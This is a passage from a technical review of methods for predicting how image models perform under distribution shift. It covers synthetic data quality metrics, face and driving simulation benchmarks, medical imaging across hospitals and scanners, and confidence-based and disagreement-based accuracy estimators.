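They also fitted SADGE on some families and tested it on the rest, in all 112 possible splits with two to five families for fitting. The median correlation rose from 0.529 with two families to 0.841 with five, but 19% of the splits gave negative correlations. In all of these, the fitting data included DIMO, where correspondence explains performance unusually well, so the fitted formula relied mostly on geometry and failed on the test families. The 0.841 may also be inflated because it comes from pooling two test families. With only one family held out, SADGE ranked variants well for DIMO and one polyp set, but poorly for the street scenes and the other polyp set.

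Zenith, Zumbrun and colleagues (2025), in *SDQM*, report a higher correlation, 0.87, for a combined score that predicts how well a model detects objects in real images. The best of the established metrics they compared it with, which measures how much of the range of real images the synthetic ones cover, reached 0.59. Among the score's components, the match in pixel brightness was one of the most informative, and the match in the number and classes of objects was the least informative. This last result is evidence against the argument in *Training-Free Metrics for Synthetic Object Detection Data* that such properties of the scene matter a great deal.

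The score is less of a forecast than it appears, though. Its most informative input comes from training a small detector on the synthetic data for ten rounds and testing it on labelled real images, and the score is meant to predict the accuracy of the same kind of detector after ten rounds. Zenith and colleagues also took all their datasets from three pairs of real and synthetic collections and shuffled the results before dividing them into fitting and test data, so their test doesn't show how well the score would work on a fourth pair. On the same test data, the rank correlation was only 0.68.

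### Synthetic faces as a test set

Synthetic images can also replace real ones in testing. Photographs of faces are sensitive personal data, so a synthetic test set would be useful if it ranked face recognition models in the same order as real photographs do. In *Benchmarking Face Recognition without Real Faces*, Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues (2026) ran 24 models on 12 synthetic and seven real datasets. In each test, a model had to decide whether two pictures showed the same person.

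The FID here uses a face recognition network instead of Inception. The table gives the range of this FID across five real datasets for half of the synthetic datasets, and the average Spearman ρ between the model rankings on synthetic and real faces.

| Synthetic dataset | FID from real faces | ρ with real rankings |
|---|---|---|
| CemiFace | 26–58 | 0.65 |
| MorphFace | 32–64 | 0.87 |
| Vec2Face | 52–92 | 0.87 |
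| Digi2Real | 93–137 | 0.73 |
| SynFace | 125–197 | 0.61 |
| ControlFace10k | 230–352 | −0.52 |

MorphFace and Vec2Face ranked the models best, although CemiFace was closer to real faces. Borsukiewicz and colleagues conclude that a low FID is "necessary but not sufficient". The results support "not sufficient" well, but "necessary" less so, because Digi2Real had a much higher FID than CemiFace and still ranked the models better. When each dataset's FID is averaged over the five real datasets, its rank correlation with ranking quality is −0.67 across all 12 datasets, but only about −0.3 among the seven closest to real faces. FID could be used to reject very unrealistic test sets, but not to choose among the more realistic ones.

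A test set of faces can look real and still contain pairs that are too easy or impossible to match. In ControlFace10k, different people look so alike that models confuse them. In SynMulti-PIE, another poor dataset, the similarity scores of same-person and different-person pairs overlap almost equally for good and bad models. Apparently, some of its pairs are too different for any reasonable model to match, and others are too alike to be a challenge. MorphFace and Vec2Face keep people distinct while varying the pictures of each person. FID doesn't directly measure how distinct the people are or how much each person's pictures vary, because it compares whole collections of images without regard to who is in them.

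### Driving systems in simulated scenes

Developers of driving systems test on simulated roads because crashes and near-misses are dangerous to stage. They need the system to behave in simulation as it would on the same real road, and visual similarity sometimes predicts whether it will. *Are NeRFs ready for autonomous driving?* (2024) used neural rendering, which learns a 3D scene from photographs, to recreate real drives. It then compared a detector's output on each real image and its copy. Agreement increased with the quality of the copies on all four visual metrics tested, most clearly on LPIPS and FID.

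Moving the virtual camera one and then two metres sideways raised FID from 52.0 to 77.0 and then 95.7, while one detector's agreement score fell from 77.4 to 68.3 and then 59.5. But a car two metres out of position is also in a less familiar situation, so image quality may not be the only cause. All the images came from the same renderer and differed mostly in rendering quality, so they resemble corruptions of increasing severity, where distance also predicted accuracy well. The distance doesn't show how much accuracy a given detector will lose, because on the same rendered images one detector lost 58% of its average precision and another lost 24%.

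The relation is less dependable across tasks. *Assessing Quality Metrics for Neural Reality Gap Input Mitigation* (2024) used image generators to make simulated driving scenes look real, then compared 13 metrics with the behaviour of two driving models. FID's correlation with prediction error was 0.64 for lane keeping and 0.24 for vehicle detection, though each figure comes from only six sets of converted images. Metrics that compare individual pairs of images often correlated with error in the wrong direction. A metric that measured only whether the vehicles or the road had kept their shape correlated with error in the right direction in all 12 cases, at 0.15 to 0.57. It apparently did better because it ignored parts of the image that mattered less to the task.

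### Whether the system uses the same evidence

A system can also give the right output in simulation for the wrong reason. It might brake for a pedestrian in the real image but for a misread sign in the synthetic one. *Quantifying Fidelity* (Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure called decisive-feature fidelity (DFF) to detect this.

It starts with a real image and a synthetic copy of the same scene. For each, an algorithm looks for the smallest set of pixels whose replacement with other plausible content would change the system's output. The search is partly random, so the researchers repeat it and average the results into a map of the regions that decide the output. They reduce both maps to a grid of 16 by 16 cells and take the mean squared difference:

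DFF distance = (1/256) Σ (mᵣ − mₛ)²

Here mᵣ and mₛ are the values of a cell in the real and synthetic maps. If the maps disagree completely in a quarter of the cells (1 in one map, 0 in the other) and match elsewhere, the distance is 0.25. The calculation needs matched pairs of images and many runs of the system, but no labels.

Safaei and colleagues applied DFF to 2,126 pairs of real street images and their rendered copies, using three systems that predict the steering angle, the drivable area and the lane lines. On held-out scenes, visual similarity measured by LPIPS was almost unrelated to whether a system gave the same output for both images (ρ = −0.02, 0.21 and −0.10). DFF distance was also only weakly related to output agreement (ρ = −0.21, −0.09 and 0.13). The researchers take these weak correlations as evidence that DFF captures something the other measures miss, but noise in the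 maps would also produce them.

They then adjusted an image generator to improve visual similarity, output agreement and DFF together. On held-out scenes, all three improved for every system, but the average DFF distance fell by only 0.064 for steering, 0.025 for drivable area and 0.008 for lane lines. In a trial on a single scene, the adjustment made the synthetic image look more like the real one, reducing the LPIPS distance for the drivable-area system from 0.610 to 0.390, and brought the system's output closer to its output on the real image. But the DFF distance rose from 0.541 to 0.577, meaning that the evidence the system used in the two images became less similar.

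The experiments don't test whether a low DFF distance means that results in simulation will hold on real roads. Meeting the pass mark doesn't show this either, because the researchers set it at the level that 90% or 95% of their own calibration pairs met and didn't link it to safe driving.

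## Medical images from other hospitals and scanners

Labels are especially expensive in medicine, because a specialist has to outline organs or tumours by hand. The differences between medical images are also less obvious than those between photographs and sketches. Two hospitals' scans of the same organ can look much alike, and the remaining differences often come from the scanner, its settings or the way software crops the image. Some of these differences affect a model's performance a great deal and others hardly at all.

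### Outlining the heart in ultrasound images

Elyasi, Dadashi Serej and colleagues studied networks that outline the left ventricle, the heart's main pumping chamber, in ultrasound images (*Domain Shift in Echocardiography*, 2026). They trained one network on each of five datasets and tested each network on all five, plus a sixth, Consensus, which has only test images. The Dice score is twice the area shared by the predicted and true outlines, divided by the sum of their areas. If each outline covers 100 pixels and they share 80, the score is 0.8.

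| Trained on | Unity | Consensus | CAMUS | EchoNet-Dynamic | EchoNet-Pediatric | HMC-QU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unity | 0.923 | 0.933 | 0.812 | 0.833 | 0.780 | 0.909 |
| CAMUS | 0.612 | 0.607 | 0.935 | 0.514 | 0.659 | 0.696 |
| EchoNet-Dynamic | 0.828 | 0.872 | 0.789 | 0.931 | 0.867 | 0.852 |
| EchoNet-Pediatric | 0.749 | 0.773 | 0.771 | 0.876 | 0.895 | 0.828 |
| HMC-QU | 0.807 | 0.801 | 0.631 | 0.777 | 0.763 | 0.926 |

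As with street scenes, transfer works better in one direction than the other. The network trained on CAMUS scored 0.514 on EchoNet-Dynamic, while the one trained on EchoNet-Dynamic scored 0.789 on CAMUS, although each scored about 0.93 on its own data. The number of training images doesn't explain this, because the HMC-QU network did better than the CAMUS network on all four of the other datasets with only 288 training images to CAMUS's 1,600. The CAMUS images come from one hospital, one scanner model and one probe, and Elyasi and colleagues suggest that a network trained on such a narrow range of images performs poorly on more varied ones.

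A single network trained on all five datasets came within 0.025 of the specialised network on each one. One network can therefore do well on all five, which means that λ in the theoretical bound is small. The losses in the table come from what each network failed to learn from its own source, not from any conflict between the datasets' labels.

Part of the apparent shift came from how the images were framed. An ultrasound picture is a fan shape on a black background, often with text around it, and datasets differ in how much of the surroundings they keep. For the results above, the researchers blacked out everything outside the fan, cropped the picture to it and resized it without stretching. With these steps, the HMC-QU network's score on EchoNet-Dynamic rose from 0.296 to 0.777, and the score for Unity to CAMUS rose from 0.599 to 0.812. But CAMUS to EchoNet-Dynamic, already the worst transfer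 in the table, fell slightly, from 0.545 to 0.514. Distances measured on uncropped scans may therefore reflect margins that are easy to remove.

The make of the scanner mattered less than one might expect. All CAMUS images come from General Electric machines, but the CAMUS network scored higher on Unity's Philips images (0.606) than on its General Electric images (0.577). The features of the General Electric images in Unity and Consensus were mixed in with those of the Philips images and lay well apart from those of CAMUS. Only three datasets record the make for each image, so this evidence is limited.

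### Telling datasets apart and predicting failure

Elyasi and colleagues measured several hundred handcrafted features of each image, such as its contrast, texture and sharpness. A linear classifier using these features identified an image's dataset with a balanced accuracy of 0.971, compared with about 0.17 for guessing. Balanced accuracy was still 0.951 after they evened out brightness and dropped every feature specific to the ventricle or the fan.

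Accuracy this close to the maximum can't show which transfers will fail. The proxy A-distance has the same weakness when styles are clearly different. In another test, neural networks also learned to identify the datasets, and maps of the regions they relied on often highlighted parts of the image with no clinical meaning.

The researchers then tried to predict the loss itself, which they defined as a network's average Dice score on its own test set minus its score on a given target image. Their regressions used up to 143 predictors. Most were distances between the target image and the source dataset, calculated for single features or groups of features. Others were properties of the source dataset, such as its size. The table shows the best result for each way of holding out data.

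| Held out from fitting | R² | Mean absolute error (Dice) |
|---|---|---|
| All transfers to one target | 0.609 | 0.081 |
| All transfers from one source | 0.476 | 0.095 |
| One source–target pair | 0.612 | 0.082 |

Explaining 61% of the variation in loss on an unseen target is a good result for this field, though somewhat optimistic, because the researchers tried many combinations of predictors and regression methods and reported the best. A more practical problem is that some of the most useful predictors, which describe the ventricle's position and texture, can only be calculated from an outline of the ventricle. The researchers seem to have used experts' outlines, since they excluded a dataset that had none. A hospital with such outlines could measure the Dice score directly. With only whole-image features, R² for unseen pairs fell from 0.612 to 0.476, and the lower figure is probably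 the fairer estimate of how well unlabelled images can predict loss.

### Five distances and three kinds of features

Elyasi and colleagues compared single distances by calculating each one for all 15 pairs of datasets and relating it to the pair's Dice score. Where a pair had scores in both directions, they averaged the two, which hides the difference between them.

They used MMD, the Wasserstein (optimal transport) distance, computed for each feature separately and then averaged, and central moment discrepancy (CMD), which adds up differences in the features' means, variances and higher moments. They also used the Kullback–Leibler and Jensen–Shannon divergences, which they computed from histograms of feature values. The features were either handcrafted or learned by one of two networks. One network was a variational autoencoder, which learns without labels to compress and rebuild images,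 and the other was trained to outline the ventricle.

For three of the distances, the table gives R² when a straight line fitted on 14 pairs predicts the fifteenth. A negative value means the line did worse than always predicting the average score.

| Features | Wasserstein | MMD² | CMD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handcrafted, all | 0.184 | 0.337 | −0.297 |
| Handcrafted, without ventricle | 0.175 | 0.360 | −0.263 |
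| Handcrafted, whole image only | 0.065 | 0.246 | −0.258 |
| Brightness evened out, all | 0.215 | 0.295 | 0.651 |
| Brightness evened out, without ventricle | 0.330 | 0.407 | 0.648 |
| Brightness evened out, whole image only | 0.430 | 0.424 | 0.640 |
| Autoencoder | 0.590 | 0.463 | −0.126 |
| Outlining network | 0.852 | 0.748 | −0.321 |

The best combination, Wasserstein distance on the outlining network's features, had a Pearson r of −0.940 with the Dice score and a mean error of 0.027. No distance was best for all features. CMD was best for handcrafted features with brightness evened out but worked poorly for both kinds of learned features. With the autoencoder's features, Wasserstein, MMD² and the two histogram divergences all had correlations of about −0.83 with Dice, while CMD's was only −0.33.

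Features from the outlining network did best, whereas Ramtoula and colleagues had found that features from a segmentation network were much worse than general-purpose ones. The results may differ because all the ultrasound images show the same organ, so features specialised for that organ still describe every dataset well, while street scenes and living rooms have much less in common.

These scores depend heavily on one dataset, CAMUS, which appears in the five pairs with the lowest Dice scores. Any distance that puts CAMUS far from the other datasets will therefore seem to predict transfer. Without CAMUS, R² falls from 0.852 to 0.371 for the best combination, from 0.590 to −0.156 for the autoencoder with Wasserstein distance, and from 0.640 to −0.637 for whole-image handcrafted features with CMD. Some of this fall is expected because scores vary much less among the remaining ten pairs. Even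 so, of these three, only the outlining network's features still gave a useful forecast.

The CMD results also depend heavily on how distance is scaled. When Elyasi and colleagues used the logarithm of one plus the distance, which leaves the order of the pairs unchanged, R² for the full set of handcrafted features with brightness evened out dropped from 0.651 to 0.009. They call the whole comparison exploratory because the 15 pairs share the same six datasets.

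They also tried to close the gap by using an image translator to redraw source images in the style of the target, then training an outlining network on both the original and redrawn images. The redrawn images resembled the target, but the translator added structures that could not occur in a real ultrasound image, and performance on the target did not improve.

### Replacing Inception features with radiomic ones

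FID's Inception features come from everyday photographs, so a natural remedy is to use features designed for scans. Konz, Osuala and colleagues (2024), in *Fréchet Radiomic Distance (FRD)*, use radiomic features, which are fixed formulas that doctors and researchers already apply to scans. One measures the disorder of the brightness values, for example, and others count how often particular grey levels occur side by side. Calculating them on the image and on four filtered versions, which separate coarse from fine detail, gives 464 numbers per image. The distance is then

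FRD(D₁, D₂) = log d(f(D₁), f(D₂))

where f gives the radiomic features and d is the square root of the Fréchet formula used for FID. FRD scales each feature by its spread in the reference dataset D₁, so unlike FID it can change when the two datasets swap roles. It remained stable with as few as ten images, and because every feature has a definition, a user can look up which ones differ.

Konz and colleagues compared it with FID and with RadFID, a Fréchet distance on features from a network trained on radiology images. In their first test, they scored each image by how far its features were from the average for a model's home domain. They measured success by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen outside image scores higher than a randomly chosen home image. The average AUC over four collections was 0.94 for radiomic features, 0.79 for features learned from everyday photographs and 0.74 for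 features learned from radiology images.

The largest difference was on breast MRI scans from two manufacturers, where the AUCs were 1.00, 0.43 and 0.35. Radiologists told the researchers that such scans are hard to tell apart by eye. But a network trained on one manufacturer's scans segmented glandular tissue with a Dice score of 0.696 on that manufacturer's scans and 0.446 on the other's. Evidently a model can be much less accurate on new images even when an expert sees almost no difference between them and the ones it was trained on.

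Detecting outside images is a different task from predicting how much worse a model will perform on them. Konz and colleagues also turned their image scores into one score for a whole dataset, which should be near 1 when the dataset comes from elsewhere. It was 1.00 for the breast scans but only 0.62 for brain scans made with a different MRI setting, even though the Dice score for tumours fell from 0.442 to 0.005 on those brain scans.

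Konz and colleagues tested forecasting more directly, by using distances between datasets to predict which of two new datasets a model would do worse on. They made ten such comparisons, using brain and abdominal scans and several tasks. Predictions based on FRD were right in eight, those based on RadFID also in eight, and those based on FID in six. Four of the comparisons use the same two brain datasets, so the ten are not independent. FRD also failed to predict a very large difference in performance. Two kinds of abdominal scan had nearly the same FRD, 7.87 and 7.55, but the network that outlined the liver scored 0.779 on the first and 0.262 on the second.

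The last comparison used six image translators, which alter scans from a source domain to look like scans from a target domain. The researchers ran a network trained on real target scans on the translated scans, then correlated its performance with each distance measure across the six translators. With a good distance measure, performance falls as distance grows, so the correlation is strongly negative.

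| Distance | All tasks | Outlining tasks, without abdominal scans |
|---|---|---|
| FRD | −0.43 | −0.58 |
| RadFID | −0.36 | −0.70 |
| FID | −0.17 | −0.34 |
| KID | −0.17 | −0.42 |
| CMMD | −0.08 | −0.08 |

FRD tracks performance better than FID, but it is not clearly better than RadFID, and its average correlation of −0.43 is moderate at best. FID failed worst on spine scans, where the translator with the best FID had visibly destroyed bone structure and produced the lowest Dice score of the six.

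RadFID did poorly when compared with specialists' judgements. Three specialists rated how realistic six sets of synthetic mammograms looked. FRD was lower for the sets they found more realistic, as it should be, but RadFID was higher. Six sets are weak evidence, but the result suggests that a distance can be useful for predicting a network's performance without matching experts' judgements of realism.

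### Correcting confidence with distance

Researchers can also use a distance to decide when to trust a model's confidence. Garg and colleagues proposed an accuracy estimator called average thresholded confidence. It sets a confidence threshold so that the share of held-out source images below it equals the classifier's error rate, then counts every target image below the threshold as wrong. The estimator tends to overestimate accuracy on natural shifts, because a classifier can be very confident about an image unlike any it was trained on.

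Roschewitz and Glocker (2023), in *Distance Matters For Improving Performance Estimation Under Covariate Shift*, add a check on each image. They take its embedding f(x) from the classifier's second-to-last layer and average the distance to the 25 nearest training embeddings n₁ to n₂₅:

a(x) = (1/25) Σₖ ‖f(x) − nₖ‖

The cut-off is the value that 99% of held-out source images fall below. Any target image beyond it counts as wrong, however confident the classifier is. If 80 of 100 images pass the confidence threshold but 12 of those lie beyond the cut-off, the estimated accuracy drops from 80% to 68%. A refined version uses a separate cut-off for each class. Neither version has to be fitted on example shifts, unlike the regressions that predict accuracy from dataset distance.

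Across 13 classification tasks and hundreds of models, the refined check cut the error of the confidence estimate by a median of 30%, or by 13% when the confidence thresholds were also set class by class. The table gives mean absolute error in percentage points for some tasks. COT, an alternative estimator, compares the classifier's predicted probabilities with the mix of classes in the source.

| Target | Confidence alone | With distance check | COT |
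|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17 (tissue slides, new hospital) | 6.86 | 4.71 | 3.07 |
| PathMNIST (tissue slides, new site) | 2.67 | 1.14 | 9.90 |
| RxRx1 (cell microscopy, new batches) | 6.02 | 3.86 | 2.36 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 6.05 | 3.28 | 4.62 |
| Wildlife cameras, new locations | 7.15 | 9.13 | 7.72 |
| PACS, trained on photographs only | 45.98 | 26.21 | 12.61 |

Distance improved the confidence estimate on all three medical and biological targets, though COT did even better on two of them. COT relies on the target having the same mix of classes as the source, so it may be less reliable where diseases are more or less common than at the original hospital. The check also improved a different kind of estimator, which counts how often two separately trained classifiers agree. Its error fell from 4.96 to 3.62 points on Camelyon17 and from 2.81 to 1.62 on PathMNIST.

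The check made the estimates worse for the wildlife cameras, because some species were missing from the held-out images and the cut-offs were therefore poor. The check can also only lower an estimate. Roschewitz and Glocker argue that this is the safer mistake, since an estimate that is too low leads someone to inspect the model, while one that is too high may hide a failure. But the estimate will be too low whenever unfamiliar images are easy for the model, as Rainey and colleagues' clean radar images were.

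### A shift that harmed and a shift that didn't

Guan and Zhou (2026), in *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model*, tested whether a hospital could use input distances alone to detect a drop in performance. They used PathGen-CLIP, a version of CLIP trained on 1.6 million captioned pathology images, and did not train it further. The model classifies tissue patches as tumour or normal by matching them to short descriptions. The reference images came from three Camelyon17 hospitals with the same type of scanner, and the new images came from two others, each with a different scanner. Half the images from each site show tumours.

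The researchers drew 20 batches of 5,000 images from each new hospital and measured their distance from the reference in four ways. They divided each distance by the typical distance between the reference and samples drawn from it, so a value of 25 means the new images are 25 times as far from the reference as its own samples typically are.

| Measure | First new hospital | Second new hospital |
|---|---|---|
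| MMD and Wasserstein distance | about 25 | about 25 |
| Mahalanobis distance | about 130 | about 270 |
| Change in the model's AUC | about −0.25 | +0.03 to +0.06 |

The Mahalanobis distance accounts for how much the reference features vary in each direction. The fourth measure, a classifier that separates new images from reference ones, also clearly flagged both hospitals. An alarm based on any of the four measures would have gone off at both hospitals, but the model got much worse at only one. It improved slightly at the other, which was further away by Mahalanobis distance.

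One possible reason is that the model was not trained on the reference images. Its training data did not include Camelyon17, so distance from the three reference hospitals may have little to do with distance from the 1.6 million pretraining images. The PACS photographs had the same problem.

Guan and Zhou's alternative is an index of how decisive the model's answers are:

C = (2/n) Σᵢ |pᵢ − 0.5|

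Here pᵢ is the tumour probability for image i, and n is the number of images. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give an index of 0.7, and probabilities of 0.53 and 0.47 give 0.06. The index fell by between 0.05 and 0.06 at the hospital where the model got worse and rose by between 0.09 and 0.12 at the other, so it moved in the right direction in every batch. A version based on entropy did the same. However, the 40 batches come from only two hospitals, and an index that rose or fell at random at each hospital would match both outcomes one time in four. The size of the change in the index also didn't predict the size of the change in AUC, because the index changed less at the hospital where AUC changed much more.

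The effect of a new hospital also depends on the model, which a measure of distance between images doesn't account for. *Multi-Center Fetal Brain Tissue Annotation (FeTA) Challenge 2022 Results* reports how well different teams' models labelled tissues in fetal brain scans from hospitals that had supplied no training data. Median performance was about the same as on scans from the training hospitals, but one model fell from fourth to thirteenth in the ranking and another rose from seventh to fourth.

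## Predicting accuracy from the model's own behaviour

The main alternatives to measuring the distance between datasets use the model's own behaviour: its accuracy on familiar images, its agreement with other models, and how it divides its probabilities among the classes on new images. One such method, difference of confidences, predicted accuracy on natural shifts with less than half the error of Fréchet distance in Guillory and colleagues' tests.

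### Accuracy on familiar data

*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) found that many models' source and target accuracies lie close to a straight line when plotted against each other, and suggested that this might hold generally. If models with source accuracies of 80% and 90% score 50% and 65% on some target, a new model with a source accuracy of 86% should score about 59%.

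In *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning*, Wenzel, Dittadi and colleagues (2022) tested this on 172 pairs of source and target datasets. They fine-tuned more than 31,000 networks of nine designs, all pretrained on ImageNet, and found four patterns.

| Pattern across models | Example |
|---|---|
| Target accuracy rises with source accuracy | DomainNet, clip art to sketches |
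| Source accuracy is nearly equal, target accuracy varies widely | PACS, sketches to photographs |
| Target accuracy is close to zero for every model | DomainNet, infographics to quick drawings |
| No clear relation | One wildlife-camera location to another |

A clear linear relationship appeared only for some pairs. It was almost perfect on the usual variants of ImageNet, which may be why earlier studies took it for a general rule. Wenzel and colleagues doubt that the sketches in the PACS example were too easy to reveal differences between good and bad networks. If they had been, the same networks should have come out best on every target, but the ranking looked largely random.

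Even so, source accuracy had the highest average rank correlation with target accuracy of the measures computed on source images. Accuracy on corrupted copies of the source images also correlated strongly, but it added little predictive information beyond ordinary source accuracy. Only accuracy on other naturally shifted datasets was a better predictor, and that requires labels for those datasets.

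Wenzel and colleagues never found a downward trend, in which models with higher source accuracy have lower target accuracy, but one is possible. Suppose 95% of the cows in the source stand on grass and 95% of the camels on sand, and in the target the background is unrelated to the animal. A model that uses only the background scores 95% on the source and 50% on the target, while one that uses only the animal's shape might score 90% on both. Among models that mix the two cues, those that rely more on the background do better on the source and worse on the target. Wenzel and colleagues suspect such cases are uncommon unless someone builds a test set to produce them. However, all their networks began with the same broad pretraining, which may protect against this. The industrial filter programs that Margraf and colleagues tested in 2026 had no such pretraining, and those that fitted their own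 dataset better did transfer slightly worse.

Source accuracy cannot rank targets for one model, because it is the same whatever the target. It is also a poor estimate of target accuracy. The nine designs had average source errors between 10.1% and 14.5%, and average target errors between 36.4% and 44.3%. Using source accuracy as the estimate would have overstated target accuracy by 26 to 30 points.

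### Agreement between models

One way to estimate accuracy on an unlabelled target is to train two networks separately and count how often they give the same answer. If the target images are hard, the networks should make different mistakes and agree less.

How well the agreement between two networks estimates their accuracy depends on how much their errors overlap. Suppose each network is right on 80% of images in a task with two classes. If their errors are independent, both are right on 64% of images and both are wrong on 4%, so they agree on 68%, which underestimates their accuracy. If they make the same errors, they agree on every image and the estimate is 100%. Agreement equals accuracy only if each network is wrong on half of the images that the other gets wrong.

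This overlap may change on a new domain. Xie and colleagues found that agreement accounted for 78.5% of the variation in error on CIFAR-10-C, the corrupted CIFAR-10 images, but only 7.1% on OfficeHome, where the domains differ in style.

### A critic that disagrees as much as possible

Disagreement can also be used to calculate a cautious limit on the error. The distance d in the classical bound is usually too large to be informative because it considers every pair of classifiers in H. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023) proposed considering only pairs that include the classifier in use, and Mishra and Liu (2025), in *ODD*, refined their method. The original method, disagreement discrepancy or Dis², has three steps:

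1. Copy the classifier. The copy is the critic.
2. Train the critic to give the same answers as the classifier on source images and different answers on target images.
3. Subtract their rate of disagreement on the source from their rate of disagreement on the target, and add the difference to the classifier's source error.

A further term allows for sampling error. With n source and m target images and a permitted failure probability δ, it is

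√[(n + 4m) ln(1/δ) / (2nm)]

For δ = 0.01, this term is about 3.4 points with 10,000 images from each domain and 10.7 points with 1,000. If the source error is 10% and the critic disagrees with the classifier on 3% of source images and 25% of target images, the upper limit on target error with 10,000 images is 10 + (25 − 3) + 3.4 = 35.4%. The classifier should therefore be right on at least 64.6% of target images.

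The argument treats the true labels as another classifier, which mostly agrees with the model on the source domain. The limit holds if the critic disagrees with the model on the target at least as much as the true labels do. The method has to assume this because training might not find the worst-case critic. It also assumes that one labelling rule fits both domains, which makes λ zero.

Mishra and Liu noticed that the critic's two training goals conflict on images that could come from either domain. Their version, overlap-aware disagreement discrepancy (ODD), trains another classifier to tell source from target and uses its output to weight each target image. An image rated 90% likely to come from the target counts almost fully towards the critic's disagreement, while one rated 20% likely counts little. The critic is therefore trained less strongly to disagree on images that resemble the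 source, which makes the limit less pessimistic.

The table gives their results on ten image benchmarks and one text benchmark, for networks trained without the adversarial methods that force domains to look alike. Coverage is the share of estimates that did not exceed the true accuracy. Errors are in percentage points.

| Method | Mean error | Coverage | Mean excess when too high |
|---|---|---|---|
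| Average confidence | 10.86 | 9.9% | 11.87 |
| Difference of confidences | 10.52 | 16.5% | 12.30 |
| Average thresholded confidence (ATC) | 6.63 | 28.6% | 8.20 |
| Confidence optimal transport (COT) | 6.95 | 25.3% | 8.58 |
| Dis² | 15.25 | 98.9% | 1.71 |
| ODD | 11.90 | 93.4% | 2.90 |

The confidence methods overestimated accuracy in 71% to 90% of cases. Because they aim to estimate accuracy itself, one would expect them to overestimate it only about half the time. ODD had almost twice the mean error of ATC, but it rarely overestimated accuracy, and then only by about 3 points. A hospital that must not deploy a bad model might reasonably prefer ODD.

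Dis² and ODD were both less reliable on networks trained adversarially to make source and target features similar, with coverage of 75% and 73% respectively. This training can discard information about the target that the critic would need to disagree with the network.

### Confidence above a threshold

Average thresholded confidence, the method of Garg and colleagues, estimates accuracy on the target domain by counting the images whose confidence exceeds a threshold. Suppose a classifier labels five held-out source images with confidences of 0.95, 0.90, 0.80, 0.65 and 0.55, and gets four right. The developer sets the threshold so that four of the five confidences lie above it, for example at 0.60. On five target images, the confidences are 0.92, 0.75, 0.58, 0.50 and 0.45. Two of these exceed 0.60, so the estimated accuracy is 40%.

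On the same images, average confidence would give an accuracy estimate of 64%, and difference of confidences would give 67%. ATC's estimate drops further here because two of the target images fall just below the threshold.

The estimate is exact whenever the number of misclassified images above the threshold equals the number of correctly classified images below it. The choice of threshold guarantees this balance on the source. Images above the threshold can still be misclassified. In the example, the one source error could be on the image with a confidence of 0.80. On the target, the estimate is too high by the share of images that are misclassified and above the threshold, minus the share that are correctly classified and below it. The method therefore fails when a shift produces many confident mistakes.

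How well average thresholded confidence (ATC) predicts accuracy varies a lot between classifiers. In *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals*, Deng, Tu and colleagues (2025) found that on corrupted ImageNet images, ATC accounted for 97.7% of the variation in accuracy for a DenseNet but only 40.9% for a more recent ConvNeXt.

### The mix of predicted classes

A classifier often assigns too many unfamiliar images to a few classes. Each prediction may have high confidence, so average confidence may not reveal the problem. But if all classes should be about equally common, an uneven mix of predictions suggests that some are wrong.

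Confidence optimal transport estimates a classifier's error on the target domain from its predicted probabilities. It matches each target prediction to a class label so that the labels have the expected proportions, usually those of the source. The cost of matching an image to a class is one minus the probability the classifier gave that class. The method chooses the matching with the lowest total cost, and the average cost per image is the estimated error.

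For example, in a task with equal numbers of cats and dogs, a classifier might give four target images cat probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6. It classifies all four as cats, with an average confidence of 80%. But the expected mix allows only two cats, so two images must be matched to "dog". The matching with the highest total probability assigns "dog" to the last two, with probabilities of 0.2 and 0.4. The four assigned labels then have an average probability of 0.6, so the estimated accuracy is 60%. Since the predicted class is always the most probable label, this estimate can never be higher than average confidence. The method corrects overconfidence only where the predicted mix is wrong, and if all four animals really are cats, the correction is a mistake.

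Deng and colleagues recommend a related score, the nuclear norm. They write the predictions for n images and k classes as a table P with one row per image, add up the singular values of P (which measure how strongly its rows vary in different directions) and scale the result:

score = ‖P‖* / √(min(n, k) · n)

For four images and two classes, the score is 1 when the model confidently assigns two images to each class, 0.71 when it confidently assigns all four to the same class, and 0.5 when it gives each class a 50% probability for every image. The score is therefore high only when predictions are confident and spread across the classes.

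On collections of altered images, the nuclear norm accounted for an average of 98.4% of the variation in one model's accuracy across datasets, compared with 97.1% for COT and 89.1% for ATC. For natural shifts, the evidence is mainly plots. Deng and colleagues found that sketches and ObjectNet, a set of household objects in unusual positions, lay close to the line fitted on corrupted images when they used the nuclear norm, and further from it with ATC.

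They also used the scores to rank many models on one target. The table gives the Spearman ρ with true performance.

| Target | ATC | COT | Nuclear norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 (new photographs) | 0.994 | 0.828 | 0.939 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 0.981 | 0.951 | 0.975 |
| CIFAR-10 with heavy noise | 0.220 | 0.955 | 0.939 |
| Camelyon17 (tissue slides, new hospital) | 0.111 | 0.682 | 0.772 |
| Wildlife cameras, new locations | 0.835 | 0.864 | 0.876 |

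ATC's ranking of models matches their actual accuracy ranking almost perfectly on ImageNet-V2 but hardly at all on the tissue slides. Its threshold depends on each model's source accuracy, which may be why it does poorly where source accuracy predicts target accuracy poorly.

The nuclear norm and COT, which rely on the class mix, became less reliable when Deng and colleagues made some classes much rarer than others in the corrupted ImageNet sets. This happened once the rarest class had fewer than about 40% as many images as the most common one. Average confidence and difference of confidences remained closely related to accuracy throughout.

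### How far apart the predicted classes lie

The Dispersion Score of Xie and colleagues uses the classifier's features instead of its probabilities. It sorts target images into groups by predicted class and measures how far the centre of each group is from the centre of all the images:

S = log [ Σⱼ mⱼ ‖μⱼ − μ‖² / (k − 1) ]

Here mⱼ is the number of images the classifier puts in class j, μⱼ is their average feature vector, μ is the average over the whole dataset, and k is the number of classes. With two classes of 50 images centred at −2 and 2, the sum is 400 and the score is 5.99. If blur moves the centres to −1 and 1, the sum is 100 and the score falls to 4.61. The sum grows with the number of images, so scores are comparable only between datasets of similar size. The method needs no training images, but converting a score into an accuracy still requires fitting a line on labelled, shifted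 datasets.

On CIFAR-10-C the score had an average R² of 0.972 over three networks. Xie and colleagues also tried the opposite quantity, how tightly the images in each predicted class cluster around their own centre, and found it largely unrelated to error. They had expected tight groups to be a good sign. Their theoretical argument rests on a known limit on the error of the best possible classifier for two classes:

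error ≤ 2P₁P₂ / (1 + P₁P₂Δ)

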